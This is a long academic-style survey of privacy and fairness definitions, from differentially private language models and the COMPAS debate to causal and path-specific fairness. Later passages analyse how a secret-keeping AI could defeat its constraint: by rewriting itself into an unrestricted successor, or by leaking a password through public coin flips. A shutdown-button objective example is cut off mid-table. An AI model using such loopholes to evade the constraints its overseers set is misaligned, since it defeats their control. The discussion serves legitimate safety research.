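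Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied what differentially private models write when they haven't learned a fact. They asked models for encyclopedia articles, then used software to split each article into single claims and check them against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a private model, and 50.4% of those by Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles didn't exist when it was trained. Private fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) had a smaller effect. On articles about AI, an older model scored 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8, though the drop from 37.7% to 33.8% could be due to chance.

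The private models' output contained false claims in place of the facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise in training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass, but with ε at 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that occurred 60 times per pass. This threshold probably doesn't carry over to much larger training runs, since VaultGemma clearly beat GPT-2 on recent AI topics with an ε of only 2. Some loss of this kind is still to be expected, because the method cannot distinguish a rare public fact from a private one.

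### Secrets that occur in many documents

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, but people usually care about protecting a fact or a person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues note that each copy counts as a separate unit. By the general rule for groups, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14, and the permitted factor from about 7 to about 1.2 million. A closer analysis might give a lower figure, but a password that appears in hundreds of files still gets much less protection than one that appears once. The memorization test doesn't show how well repeated secrets are protected, because it sampled the training data broadly and did not look for them.

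Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, propose making the secret the unit. In their example, a trading company trains a coding assistant on its own software and doesn't want the assistant to reveal one team's trading algorithm to another team. The company lists its secrets and marks which files contain each one. The two datasets being compared then differ only in the content of one secret, wherever it occurs.

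The proposal is weaker than differential privacy in other respects. It doesn't hide that a secret exists, and it lets the company protect some secrets more than others. It limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing the secret, rather than every change in probability. For each secret, the company assumes that the attacker could guess it with probability at most p before seeing the model, and requires that the attacker's chance of reconstructing it afterward be at most r.

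Common secrets would normally force the company to add a lot of noise for the whole dataset. Ganesh and colleagues avoid this by giving each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which determines how often training uses it. They choose the weights to

$$\text{maximize }\sum_i w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\text{ contains }j}w_i\le c\,\mu_j\ \text{ for every secret } j.$$

Here μⱼ is larger for secrets that need less protection, and c controls how much data to give up in exchange for less noise. In a test on abstracts of scientific papers, the secrets were 100,000 uncommon words, most of which appeared in 50 to 100 abstracts. The weighting cut the required noise by a factor of about eight, and the model's error on new text was about 7.5% lower than with private training on all the data.

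The test used p = 10⁻¹⁰ and values of r between 0.0002 and 0.001, so the attacker's chance could rise by a factor of millions and still be at most one in a thousand. That limit is reasonable for an algorithm or a long password, which is nearly impossible to guess without the model. It gives much less protection to a yes-or-no fact such as a diagnosis, which an attacker can guess at least half the time without the model.

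The company also has to know its secrets in advance. Ganesh and colleagues say that identifying them, and finding every example that contains them, is perhaps the hardest part, and they leave that problem unsolved. Software offers some clues, such as which files import a sensitive library, but ordinary text offers fewer. Theorists of contextual privacy would say that the same sentence can be a secret in one setting and not in another. If someone notices a secret only after training, the company would have to retrain the model or try unlearning, which aims to remove the secret's influence from the finished model.

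## The view that the output must reveal nothing about the protected fact

Noninterference and differential privacy both restrict how an output may change when someone edits a record. Another tradition requires the outputs a system actually produces to be statistically independent of the protected variable. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, trace this condition to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy for ciphers. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing from a perfect cipher, so independence allows encrypted messages, which noninterference treats as leaks.

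The main argument for judging outputs is that doing so catches proxies, such as area for the bank that lent only to the north. Outsiders can also test for independence. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the decision, the group and the true outcome. When each of these has two values, an auditor has eight proportions to estimate. Companies often keep their formulas and training data private, so this may be the only analysis an outsider can do. The auditor also doesn't have to decide which inputs are legitimate or what causes what.

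### Three fairness conditions

Let G be a person's group, Y the true outcome and D the decision. Suppose that a tool flags some criminal defendants as likely to reoffend. Three popular requirements are all independence conditions:

| Requirement | Condition | Meaning for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | D is independent of G | It flags the same share of each group |
| Equal error rates | D is independent of G, given Y | Among people who will reoffend, it flags the same share of each group, and likewise among people who won't |
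| Calibration | Y is independent of G, given D | A flag implies the same chance of reoffending in each group, and so does the lack of one |

Only demographic parity prevents the decision from revealing anything about the group to someone who knows nothing else. Under equal error rates, someone who already knows the outcome learns nothing more about the group from the decision. Calibration instead limits what the group reveals about the outcome, so someone who has seen the decision can't predict the outcome any better by also learning the group.

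Hardt and colleagues object that a company could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly hiring the same share of the other. They also object that demographic parity forbids perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in outcomes. Requiring equal error rates always allows perfect prediction, but it relies on the recorded outcomes being right. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues point out in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) that a model that perfectly reproduces biased past decisions has no errors to equalize.

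Hardt and colleagues equalize error rates by using a different cut-off score for each group, sometimes with a random choice between two cut-offs. This works on an existing score without retraining, but unlike blind hiring, it requires knowing each person's group. A developer could also impose independence earlier, by trying to remove information about the group from a model's internal states.

### Why the conditions conflict

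In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both findings can be true, and that the second makes some imbalance in error rates unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

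The argument needs four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

Correct flags make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group, and false flags make up a share (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. So (1 − p)FPR equals p(1 − FNR) times (1 − PPV)/PPV, and dividing by 1 − p gives

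$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and each group has 100 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| False flags | 10 | 4 |
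| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

One flag in five is false in each group. But the first group has more flags and fewer people who won't reoffend, so a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged there as in the second group. Changing the cut-off for one group could equalize the false positive rates, but then PPV or FNR would differ. A useful tool can equalize all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its flags are never wrong. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for graded scores.

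When base rates differ, demographic parity conflicts with both equal error rates and calibration. The tool flags a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of each group, where p is the group's base rate. If error rates are equal but base rates differ, these shares can match only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. The tool would then flag reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, making it useless for predicting reoffending. Under calibration, flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and so do unflagged people. If the tool also flagged equal shares of both groups, their base rates would have to be equal.

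Which condition matters most depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives them longer sentences. If a flag adds 12 months, people in the example who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 extra months in the first group and 0.6 in the second. This seems a good reason to care about false positive rates in sentencing. The argument is weaker if flagged people get extra help instead.

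### What equal rates can hide

Hardt and colleagues prove that oblivious tests can't distinguish mechanisms that produce the same statistics. In an example by Dutta and colleagues, a company advertises a programming job only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. Half of each gender has strong skills, so the ad reaches the same share of men and women. The company would therefore pass a test for demographic parity, like the bank that equalized its loan rates by using ID numbers.

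The same thing can happen with two protected attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) considers a population divided evenly by race and gender. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women has equal acceptance rates by race and by gender, but rejects every black woman and white man. An auditor could check the four combinations, but can't require equal rates in every possible subgroup, because no system that accepts some people and rejects others can achieve that.

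More data about each person helps only up to a point. Dutta and colleagues want a measure of bias that exempts job-critical features, such as weightlifting ability for firefighters. The measure should be zero when gender has no causal influence on the decision, and should also detect hidden bias like that in the advertisement. They prove that no measure can meet these and their four other requirements if it is computed from the data's distribution alone, without taking into account which variables influence which.

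### An AI that keeps a secret

Donald Hobson's secret-keeping AI, mentioned earlier, applies independence to an agent. A policy gives the probability of each action in each possible world. The AI has a prior (a starting probability for each world) and a utility function that scores each action in each world. Hobson first discards policies that are physically impossible because they rely on information the AI won't have. He then discards those whose actions carry information about a chosen secret. The AI follows the remaining policy with the highest expected utility.

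Hobson's formula doesn't match this description. It requires the policy's *expected utility* to be the same for every value of the secret, whereas his text requires zero mutual information between the secret and the AI's actions. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1 for opening a locked door. A policy of typing the correct code has an expected utility of 1 whatever the code is, so it satisfies the formula while revealing the code. A policy of always typing 123 reveals nothing but fails the formula, because it works only if the code is 123. The discussion below uses the condition in the text, which is

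$$\Pr[\text{action}=a\mid \text{secret}=t]\ \text{is the same for every } t,$$

for each action a.

This view is attractive because it allows the AI to know the secret. If the secret is a password, the AI can't use it even after watching someone type it. If people often use their dog's name as a password, the AI must also act as if it didn't know the dog's name. Hobson also suggests treating much broader knowledge as secret. Protecting an understanding of network protocols would produce an AI that can't hack, and protecting an understanding of human psychology would produce one that can't brainwash people.

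Broad secrets are likely to work badly because they are related to much else, but Hobson's example shows that even a door code can cause problems. Suppose that in every world the AI considers possible, a burglar tries the codes from 000 up to 500, enters if one works and otherwise gives up. If the burglar is inside, the code must be 500 or lower. Calling the police only when the burglar is inside would reveal this, so the AI is not allowed to do it. If the AI also considers worlds where the burglar starts at 999 and works down to 501, and these are equally likely, the burglar gets in half the time whatever the code is, so the AI is allowed to call the police.

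So both whether the AI may report a burglary and whether the code stays protected depend on how the AI thinks burglars count. If the AI considers both directions equally likely and calls the police, a neighbor who knows that local burglars always count upward can infer that the code is 500 or lower. Hobson promises secrecy only from observers who share the AI's prior. Disagreement about which codes are likely, however, does not weaken the protection. Halpern and O'Neill prove that if every observation is equally probable under each value of a secret, observers learn nothing about the secret, regardless of how likely they thought each value was.

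Strange worlds in the prior can also make the AI useless. Hobson imagines that the secret is the design of a superweapon, and that most of the worlds under consideration are two-dimensional, with different physics and different superweapons. The AI can't show any knowledge of ordinary physics, because that would reveal which kind of world it is in and rule out some designs. Making the two-dimensional worlds rare wouldn't solve this, since the condition compares every possible value of the secret, however unlikely. Also allowing a small leak could solve it, because mutual information is an average and rare worlds add little to it.

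Hobson's remedy is to make the secret a random number unconnected to anything else in the world. The AI can then act normally, except toward things that people have changed according to the number. This seems workable for passwords, but it means no longer trying to hide psychology or network protocols.

Self-modification is a harder problem. The AI could rewrite itself as an ordinary AI that doesn't yet know the secret but is free to learn and use it. This action is the same whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing and the condition allows it. The AI also has a reason to do it, because an unrestricted successor can achieve more of its goal. Counting the successor's actions as the AI's own would close this loophole. But an AI can also act through people or other programs, and if everything they later do counts as its output, it could hardly help anyone who has to type a password.

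### Secrets hidden by a coin flip

Hobson noticed another loophole. Suppose the secret is one bit of a password. The AI watches someone flip a coin in public, and writes 0 if the password bit matches the coin and 1 if it doesn't:

| Password bit | Coin | AI writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a fair coin, the AI writes 1 half the time whether the password bit is 0 or 1. The mutual information between the password bit and the writing is therefore zero, and the policy passes. But anyone who saw the coin can work out the password bit. The AI can reveal a whole password with one coin flip per bit and still pass, as long as it never writes down the flips.

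Hobson tentatively suggests a stronger condition: the output must carry no information about the secret "even when conditioned on an arbitrary function of the input." This rules out the coin trick, because the function can be the coin. Taken literally, though, the condition is far too strong. Suppose the AI has seen the password bit and tells people whether it is raining. Consider the function that equals 1 when either the password bit is 1 or it is raining, but not both. Someone who knew the value of this function could work out the password bit from the weather report. Because the condition covers every function, it forbids the report, even though no real observer knows that value.

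This problem arises whenever the AI's behavior depends on its input at all, because there are then two inputs with different secrets that lead to different behavior. Some function of the input singles out that pair, and anyone who knows its value can learn something about the secret from the AI's behavior. To avoid this, an AI that has seen the secret would have to ignore all its inputs.

A more reasonable condition covers only what observers actually know. If C is that knowledge, the requirement is

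$$I(\text{action};\text{secret}\mid C)=0.$$

This view forbids the coin trick when the coin flips are public, and it allows the weather report. But the designer has to anticipate everything observers know or might find out later. If someone privately records the coin flips and publishes them next year, observers can then work out the password.

A similar trick appears in a 1990 example from Wittbold and Johnson, which Halpern and O'Neill repeat. A machine shows a random bit to a secret user, receives a bit in return, and publishes whether the two differ. Either reply could have produced either published bit, so the public learns nothing about the reply. But a malicious program on the secret side sees the random bit before replying, so it can choose its reply to control the published bit and send messages in plain text.

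Wittbold and Johnson required that the set of things the public might see be the same whatever strategy the secret side follows. In *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014) show that this is strictly stronger than hiding the replies, and that checking it can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the machine. The condition suits a component that should send nothing to the public, but not an assistant that is supposed to answer questions, because different strategies for answering produce different answers.

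### The most informative output that reveals nothing

Hobson's AI chooses the best policy among those that reveal nothing. Strack and Yang (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Signals*, determine how useful such a policy can be in the case of a single message about a person. They call a message privacy-preserving if no version of it changes the probability of any protected fact.

Suppose a bank can predict perfectly who will repay a loan. Out of 100 people in each group, 75 will repay in group A and 25 in group B. Announcing the predictions would reveal something about group, since most of the people who will repay belong to A. Strack and Yang's solution is to rank people within their own group, from least to most likely to repay, and announce only the rank. Ties are broken at random. Every group has the same spread of ranks, so a rank says nothing about group. In this example, the ranks amount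 to three messages:

| Message | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 25 who will default | 25 who will default |
| Middle half | 50 who will repay | 50 who will default |
| Top quarter | 25 who will repay | 25 who will repay |

The messages reveal whether an applicant will repay in half of cases and give no information about repayment in the other half. They therefore carry 0.5 bits about repayment, while the bank's predictions carry 1 bit. The bank loses 0.5 bits, more than twice the 0.19 bits that an applicant's group provides about repayment. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) finds that the loss is always greater than the information the protected fact provides about the outcome, unless that fact reveals nothing or everything about the outcome.

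The ranks depend on group membership in a way that noninterference forbids. Every member of B who will repay gets the top message, while two-thirds of the members of A who will repay get the middle one. The coin-flip loophole also remains, because anyone who learns that a person in the middle half repaid can conclude that the person belongs to A.

Ranking is the best method when the outcome is yes or no, provided the bank doesn't care about group for its own sake. With more possible outcomes, there may be no single best message. In one of Strack and Yang's examples, half of the first group has a value of 0 and half has 1, while half of the second group has 1 and half has 2. Ranking puts the first group's 0s with the second group's 1s, and the first group's 1s with the second group's 2s. Reversing the order in one group instead puts all the 1s together, and the 0s with the 2s. Ranking is better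 for estimating someone's value, but the reversed order is better for finding people whose value is exactly 1. Strack and Yang prove that, for values on a single scale, every privacy-preserving message comes from reordering the ranks within each group and possibly adding noise.

*Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) extends this to rules that allow a limited leak. The sender first publishes the permitted hint about the protected fact, then applies the same kind of ranking within each group of people who received the same hint.

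Strack and Yang also propose that a regulator let a company use any data and any algorithm to make predictions, but require it to convert the predictions into ranks within each group before acting on them. The regulator could also name factors that may legitimately matter, such as credit history, and require independence only among people who are alike in those respects. To check compliance, the regulator would need to see only the decisions, the groups and these factors.

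Independence doesn't necessarily help the group that a law is meant to protect. Strack and Yang consider a seller who knows what each customer would pay but must offer both groups the same spread of prices. Suppose the groups are equally large. In the first, half the members would pay $10 and half $14, and in the second, half would pay $12 and half $16. Without the rule, the seller charges everyone their maximum. With it, the seller's best option is to pair customers across the groups by rank and charge each pair the lower amount, so the prices are $10 and $14. Members of the first group still pay their maximum, while everyone in the second group, which is willing to pay more, saves $2.

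## The view that only some causal routes are forbidden

Neither independence nor noninterference distinguishes among the causal routes from the protected variable to the decision, but people usually object to some of these routes and accept others.

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and their admission rate was slightly higher than men's after adjustment for department (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, 2017). In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of gender on admission through department choice is not unfair. If the committees had marked women down instead, the overall gap could have been the same size, but few people would defend it.

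*Wrong side of the tracks* (DeDeo, 2016) considers a scholarship fund which finds that physically fit applicants do better later. Perhaps fitness reflects persistence, which seems fair to reward. Or perhaps wealthier children have better playgrounds and better access to job networks, in which case the fund would be rewarding wealth. The correlation between fitness and later success could be identical in both cases.

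### Counterfactual fairness

The strictest causal requirement comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person must be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group, allowing for everything else in the person's life that would then have been different:

$$\Pr[D_{G\leftarrow g'}=d\mid X=x,\,G=g]=\Pr[D=d\mid X=x,\,G=g].$$

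Here g is the person's actual group, x is the rest of the file, and D with the subscript is the decision that would follow if an intervention set the group to g′.

To check this for the 200 loan applicants, we need to specify how a person's group affects where they live. Suppose the two groups are equally wealthy, but sellers in the north charge members of B extra. The richest 80 members of A can afford to live there, but only the richest 20 members of B can. A member of A who lives in the north gets a loan under Rule 1 (lend to everyone in the north).

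1. *Infer the background facts.* This person is among the richest 80 in A, so there is a 1 in 4 chance that they are among the richest 20.
2. *Change the group.* Make the person a member of B and leave their wealth alone.
3. *Recompute.* They can now afford the north only if they are among the richest 20, so their chance of a loan is 25% instead of 100%.

Rule 1 therefore fails. The decision would flip for 120 applicants and stay the same only for the richest 20 and the poorest 20 in each group. Changing only the letter in the file flipped no decisions.

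Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on survey data from 21,790 US law students. In one version, they assumed that race and sex shift college grades and admission test scores by fixed amounts, subtracted those amounts, and predicted first-year law grades from what was left. The prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The loss of accuracy is fairly small, if the assumption is right.

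### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness forbids every route that starts from the protected variable. This is too strict for a medical model, as *SPARC* (2024) points out, because some diseases occur mostly in one gender. Path-specific fairness forbids only a chosen set of routes, Π. The changed group affects the calculation along those routes, while everything else behaves as if the group had stayed the same. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the requirement as

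$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\Pi,G,g'}\mid W]=\mathbb{E}[D\mid W],$$

where W is the set of features by which applicants count as alike. The chance of a good decision must be the same, on average, with and without the change.

The verdict on Rule 1 now depends on whether the route through place of residence is legitimate:

| Forbidden routes | Decisions that flip under Rule 1 | Decisions that flip under Rule 2 |
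|---|---|---|
| Only the direct route from group to decision | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| The direct route and the route through area | 120 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The bank might argue that northern houses are better security for a loan. A critic might answer that unfair sellers kept members of B out of the north, and that the bank is now disadvantaging them a second time. The bank and the critic can agree on every number and still disagree about the verdict. Rule 2, which lends to members of A with even ID numbers and members of B with odd ones, fails in both rows.

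A single variable can carry both legitimate and illegitimate influence. In an example by Nilforoshan and colleagues, race affects children's educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared they are for college. Both opportunities and preparation affect their admission test scores. A college might accept the route through preparation but reject the direct route from opportunities to the score, for instance through access to test coaching. To check the rejected route, one changes an applicant's race, recalculates their opportunities, and recalculates the score from the new opportunities and the old preparation. Chiappa and Gillam propose a similar correction that removes only the part of the score that came along a forbidden route, so the college can still use the rest.

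This view requires someone to decide which causal routes to forbid. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, think the choice depends on the job. For example, a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. They also cite a US appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same." They interpret this as changing the person's group while holding their qualifications fixed, which forbids only the direct route from group to decision.

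The default rule determines whether a route that nobody has examined is allowed. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a skeptical default, which forbids every route unless it passes through a variable that people have accepted as legitimate, and a benevolent default, which allows every route unless it passes through a listed proxy. Designers face the same choice with AI agents whose objectives exclude effects along certain routes.

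### Proxy use

A bank can examine its own program even if it has no agreed account of why people live where they do. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) therefore looks for forbidden routes inside the program. A program makes *proxy use* of a protected variable if some intermediate step in its calculation is strongly associated with that variable and also influences the result.

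In their example, two postcodes are mostly white and two are mostly black. A bank that lends only in the two mostly white postcodes uses a proxy for race. If it instead lends only in one mostly white and one mostly black postcode, it still uses postcodes but not as a proxy, because whether a postcode is on its list is unrelated to race.

The definition can also identify a proxy when groups get loans at equal rates. Suppose our bank lent to northerners with even ID numbers and southerners with odd ones. Half of each group would get loans, but the step "is the area north?" predicts an applicant's group and affects every decision.

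Both properties come in degrees. Datta and colleagues measure association by dividing the mutual information between the step and the protected variable by the total information in the pair. The result is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. They measure influence as the chance that the decision would change if the step's result were replaced with that of another randomly chosen person. For area under Rule 1, the association is 0.28/1.72, or about 0.16, and the influence is 0.5. An auditor who ignored associations below 0.2 would clear the bank, despite its loan rates of 80% and 20%.

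Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's input-output behavior can meet four reasonable conditions:

- Using the protected variable itself counts as proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from other inputs doesn't remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- A program whose inputs are all independent of the protected variable has no proxy use.

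A proxy's effect can cancel out when a program's steps are combined into one function, so the definition depends on how the program is written. Two programs that always give the same answers can therefore be classified differently. The definition also leaves people to judge whether a given proxy use is acceptable, for example because of business necessity.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, thinks that association plus influence covers too much. Suppose a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, and it predicts which exit members will use based on which locker room they are in. The locker room is a perfect proxy for sex and determines the prediction, but it is odd to call this sex discrimination. A definition by Prince and Schwarcz, which *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses, avoids this problem by counting a proxy only if it predicts the outcome *because*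 the protected trait is causally linked to the outcome. The locker room predicts the exit because of where it is in the building, so it doesn't count. But applying this definition requires knowing why a proxy works, so it again requires a causal account of the world.

### Disputes about the graph

That account is often impossible to test. Suppose that where the 200 applicants live depends on their neighbors rather than their wealth, with 80% of each group choosing the side of town where most of their own group lives and 20% choosing the other side. This explanation fits the bank's files exactly as well as the one based on wealth. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at birth couldn't distinguish the two, since 80% of A and 20% of B would end up in the north either way.

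Yet a rule can be counterfactually fair under one story and not under another. Suppose a bank lends only to northern members of A and southern members of B. Under the neighbor story, anyone who changed group would also switch between north and south, so every decision would stay the same. Under the wealth story, a quarter of the northern members of A would still live in the north as members of B, and the bank would refuse them.

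Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. Even agreeing on the graph isn't always enough to estimate an effect. In the college example, opportunities take their changed value on the route through coaching and their actual value on the route through preparation. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) notes that data can't determine effects of this kind without further assumptions. In such cases, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure than make a correction that might leave the discrimination in place.

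Defenders reply that other fairness requirements also rest on beliefs about causes, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models have the advantage of making those beliefs explicit. A bank could also make weaker assumptions by using only facts that group membership doesn't affect. This requires no equations, though Kusner and colleagues expect few such facts to exist. In our example, only the ID number would be left.

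### What it means to change someone's race

Some critics think that the question "what if this person had been of another race?" has no clear meaning, however good the data. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) compares race and sex to religious status. Being religious consists of certain beliefs and practices rather than causing them. A causal arrow from sex to choice of department treats sex as a separate thing that would stay the same without the arrow. If social facts like these are part of what sex is, removing the arrow changes the category itself. Likewise, if living in the south is part of what it means to belong to B in this town, there may be no fact about where the same person would have lived as a member of A.

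Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They think denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive.

Others change something more definite, such as the race that an employer perceives. Researchers have done this by sending employers identical résumés under names that sound white or black. Kilbertus and colleagues separate race from proxies such as names, and require that the distribution of predictions stay the same when the proxy is set to a different value. Datta, Sen and Tschantz change only the recorded entry. This is easy with software, because an auditor can rerun the program with a different input. But such a test misses whatever happened earlier, such as discrimination by sellers that kept members of B out of the north.

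### Impossible applicants

Changing one field can also produce a file that could not belong to anyone. If the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, no man could have the file that results from changing "female" to "male" for someone who took it, so the program's answer for that file is not evidence about fairness. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show that ignoring such constraints can lead us to find unfairness where there is none or miss it where it exists.

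In their first case, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so the rule admits exactly those who are unemployed, and the decision to admit an unemployed person is fair. The decision seems to depend on maternity leave only because the rule would reject someone who was both unemployed and on maternity leave, and no such person can exist.

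The second case is an adoption agency that may consider whether a child is of the same race as each parent, but not whether the parents are of the same race as each other. It approves an adoption in two situations:

- The child is of the same race as both parents.
- The child is of a different race from both parents, and the parents are of the same race as each other.

When both parents and the child are of the same race, the first condition seems to justify approval without using the forbidden fact. But two parents who are both of the child's race must be of the same race as each other. Across all possible families, the agency approves every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race couple.

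Cooper and Bousdira therefore judge a decision by its explanations. An explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision for every possible person, and it doesn't count if a more general explanation covers the same cases and more. They call a decision unfair if every remaining explanation includes a protected feature. This test handles logical constraints but not ordinary correlations. Rule 1 would still pass, for example, because some members of B live in the north.

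### When a fair policy is worse for everyone

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if everyone accepts the graph. Under the wealth story, counterfactual fairness allows our bank nothing better than a lottery:

1. Northern members of B would still live in the north as members of A, so both northern groups must have the same chance of a loan.
2. Northern members of A would live in the north with probability 1/4 as members of B, and in the south with probability 3/4. Their chance must equal the weighted average for those two groups, so southern members of B must have the same chance too.
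3. Southern members of A would still live in the south as members of B, so they must also have that chance.

The bank could still select people by ID number, but that would amount to a lottery.

Suppose that 90% of northerners and 50% of southerners would repay, and that the bank can make 100 loans. A lottery gives about 50 loans to each group, and about 70 borrowers repay. If the bank instead lends to 45 northern members of A, 20 northern members of B and 35 southern members of B, about 76 repay and B gets 55 loans. Someone who cares about repayment, loans to B, or both should prefer this to the lottery.

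Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that path-specific fairness forces a lottery in their college example too, when W includes everything the college observes. The general result requires that, among people who are alike in everything race doesn't affect, a change of race could turn any file into any other. If the data also included age, and race didn't affect age, the college could select only by age. The result doesn't apply if race shifts every score by the same amount, as Kusner and colleagues assumed for law students. The college could then use cut-offs that differ by that amount.

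A broader theorem covers path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, and two related criteria. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who wouldn't. For almost every possible population, any policy that meets one of these criteria is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that some other policy within the same budget is better according to every decision-maker in a certain class. These decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, but may disagree about how much diversity matters. The theorem also assumes that each group has some applicants worth admitting, and that the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously across applicants. For path-specific fairness, W must sort people into finitely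 many categories, at least two of which include members of every group.

The intuition is that the best policies use a cut-off for each group, and the criteria leave too little freedom to choose the cut-offs. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, so one group's cut-off determines the other's, and the budget then fixes both. It also requires equal rates among applicants who wouldn't graduate, but the cut-offs can no longer be adjusted, so these rates match only by coincidence. "Almost every" means that such coincidences have probability zero.

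The theorem sets no minimum size for the loss, though in a simulation with 100,000 applicants the loss was sometimes substantial. The problem isn't specific to causal criteria, since a similar argument applies to ordinary equal error rates. The theorem also compares policies only by their results, here graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to let race affect a decision through a certain route could accept worse results to prevent it. The better policy may also be forbidden, because it can require a different cut-off for each group, which noninterference doesn't allow.

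## Objectives that give no credit for effects through a protected part of the world

Path-specific fairness forbids certain causal routes from a person's group to a decision. AI safety researchers have applied the same mathematics to the routes from an agent's decision to its reward. For example, an agent that recommends articles can earn clicks by finding articles that users already like, or by changing what they like. Its designers could give it no credit for clicks gained by changing users' tastes. This limits the agent's reasons for acting, but still allows it to know about users' tastes and even to change them as a side effect.

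### Ignoring effects through a channel

Chris Olah came up with an objective of this kind, and Jessica Taylor formalized it in 2016 in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let A be the agent's action, B the protected variable and C the outcome, which a utility function U scores. The agent should choose A for its effect on C, ignoring any effect that runs through B. If B is, for instance, the program that calculates the agent's reward, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it.

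Taylor's formula uses two probability distributions over actions. The first, d, describes what the agent actually does, and it determines B. The second, d′, is an alternative under consideration, and it determines everything else:

$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}[U(C)],\quad\text{where } A\sim d,\ \ A'\sim d',\ \ B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\ \ C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)).$$

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and *do* marks an intervention. A distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ scores higher than d, so the agent takes the probabilities of B as given and responds to them as well as it can, but they must be the probabilities that its own behavior produces.

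Taylor tries this on an agent with a shutdown button. If no one presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If someone presses it, utility depends on whether the agent shuts down. Making 10 paperclips leads people to press the button.

| Action | Resulting state of the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
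| 2. Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
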